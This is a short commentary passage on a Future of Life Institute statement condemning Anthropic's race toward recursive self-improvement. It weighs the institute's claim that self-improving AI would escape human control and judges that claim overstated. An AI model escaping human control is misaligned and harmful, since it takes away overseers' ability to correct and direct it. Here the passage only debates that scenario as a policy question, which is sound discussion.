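In November the Future of Life Institute backed a statement urging people to reject Anthropic's "reckless bid for technological dominance". Signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. The institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) accuses the company of warning the public about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage. It cites Anthropic's share-sale filing, in which the company reportedly says that Claude writes over 90 per cent of its code, and that it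 may "imminently" reach its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI.

The institute overstates the agreement among experts when it says most of them believe self-improving AI would escape human control. The surveys don't establish this, and even Hinton and his co-authors call an intelligence explosion uncertain. The institute's criticism of Anthropic's conduct is harder to answer. Anthropic can repeat its argument against stopping alone, but the institute wants it to stop immediately and also push for laws that would make its competitors stop.
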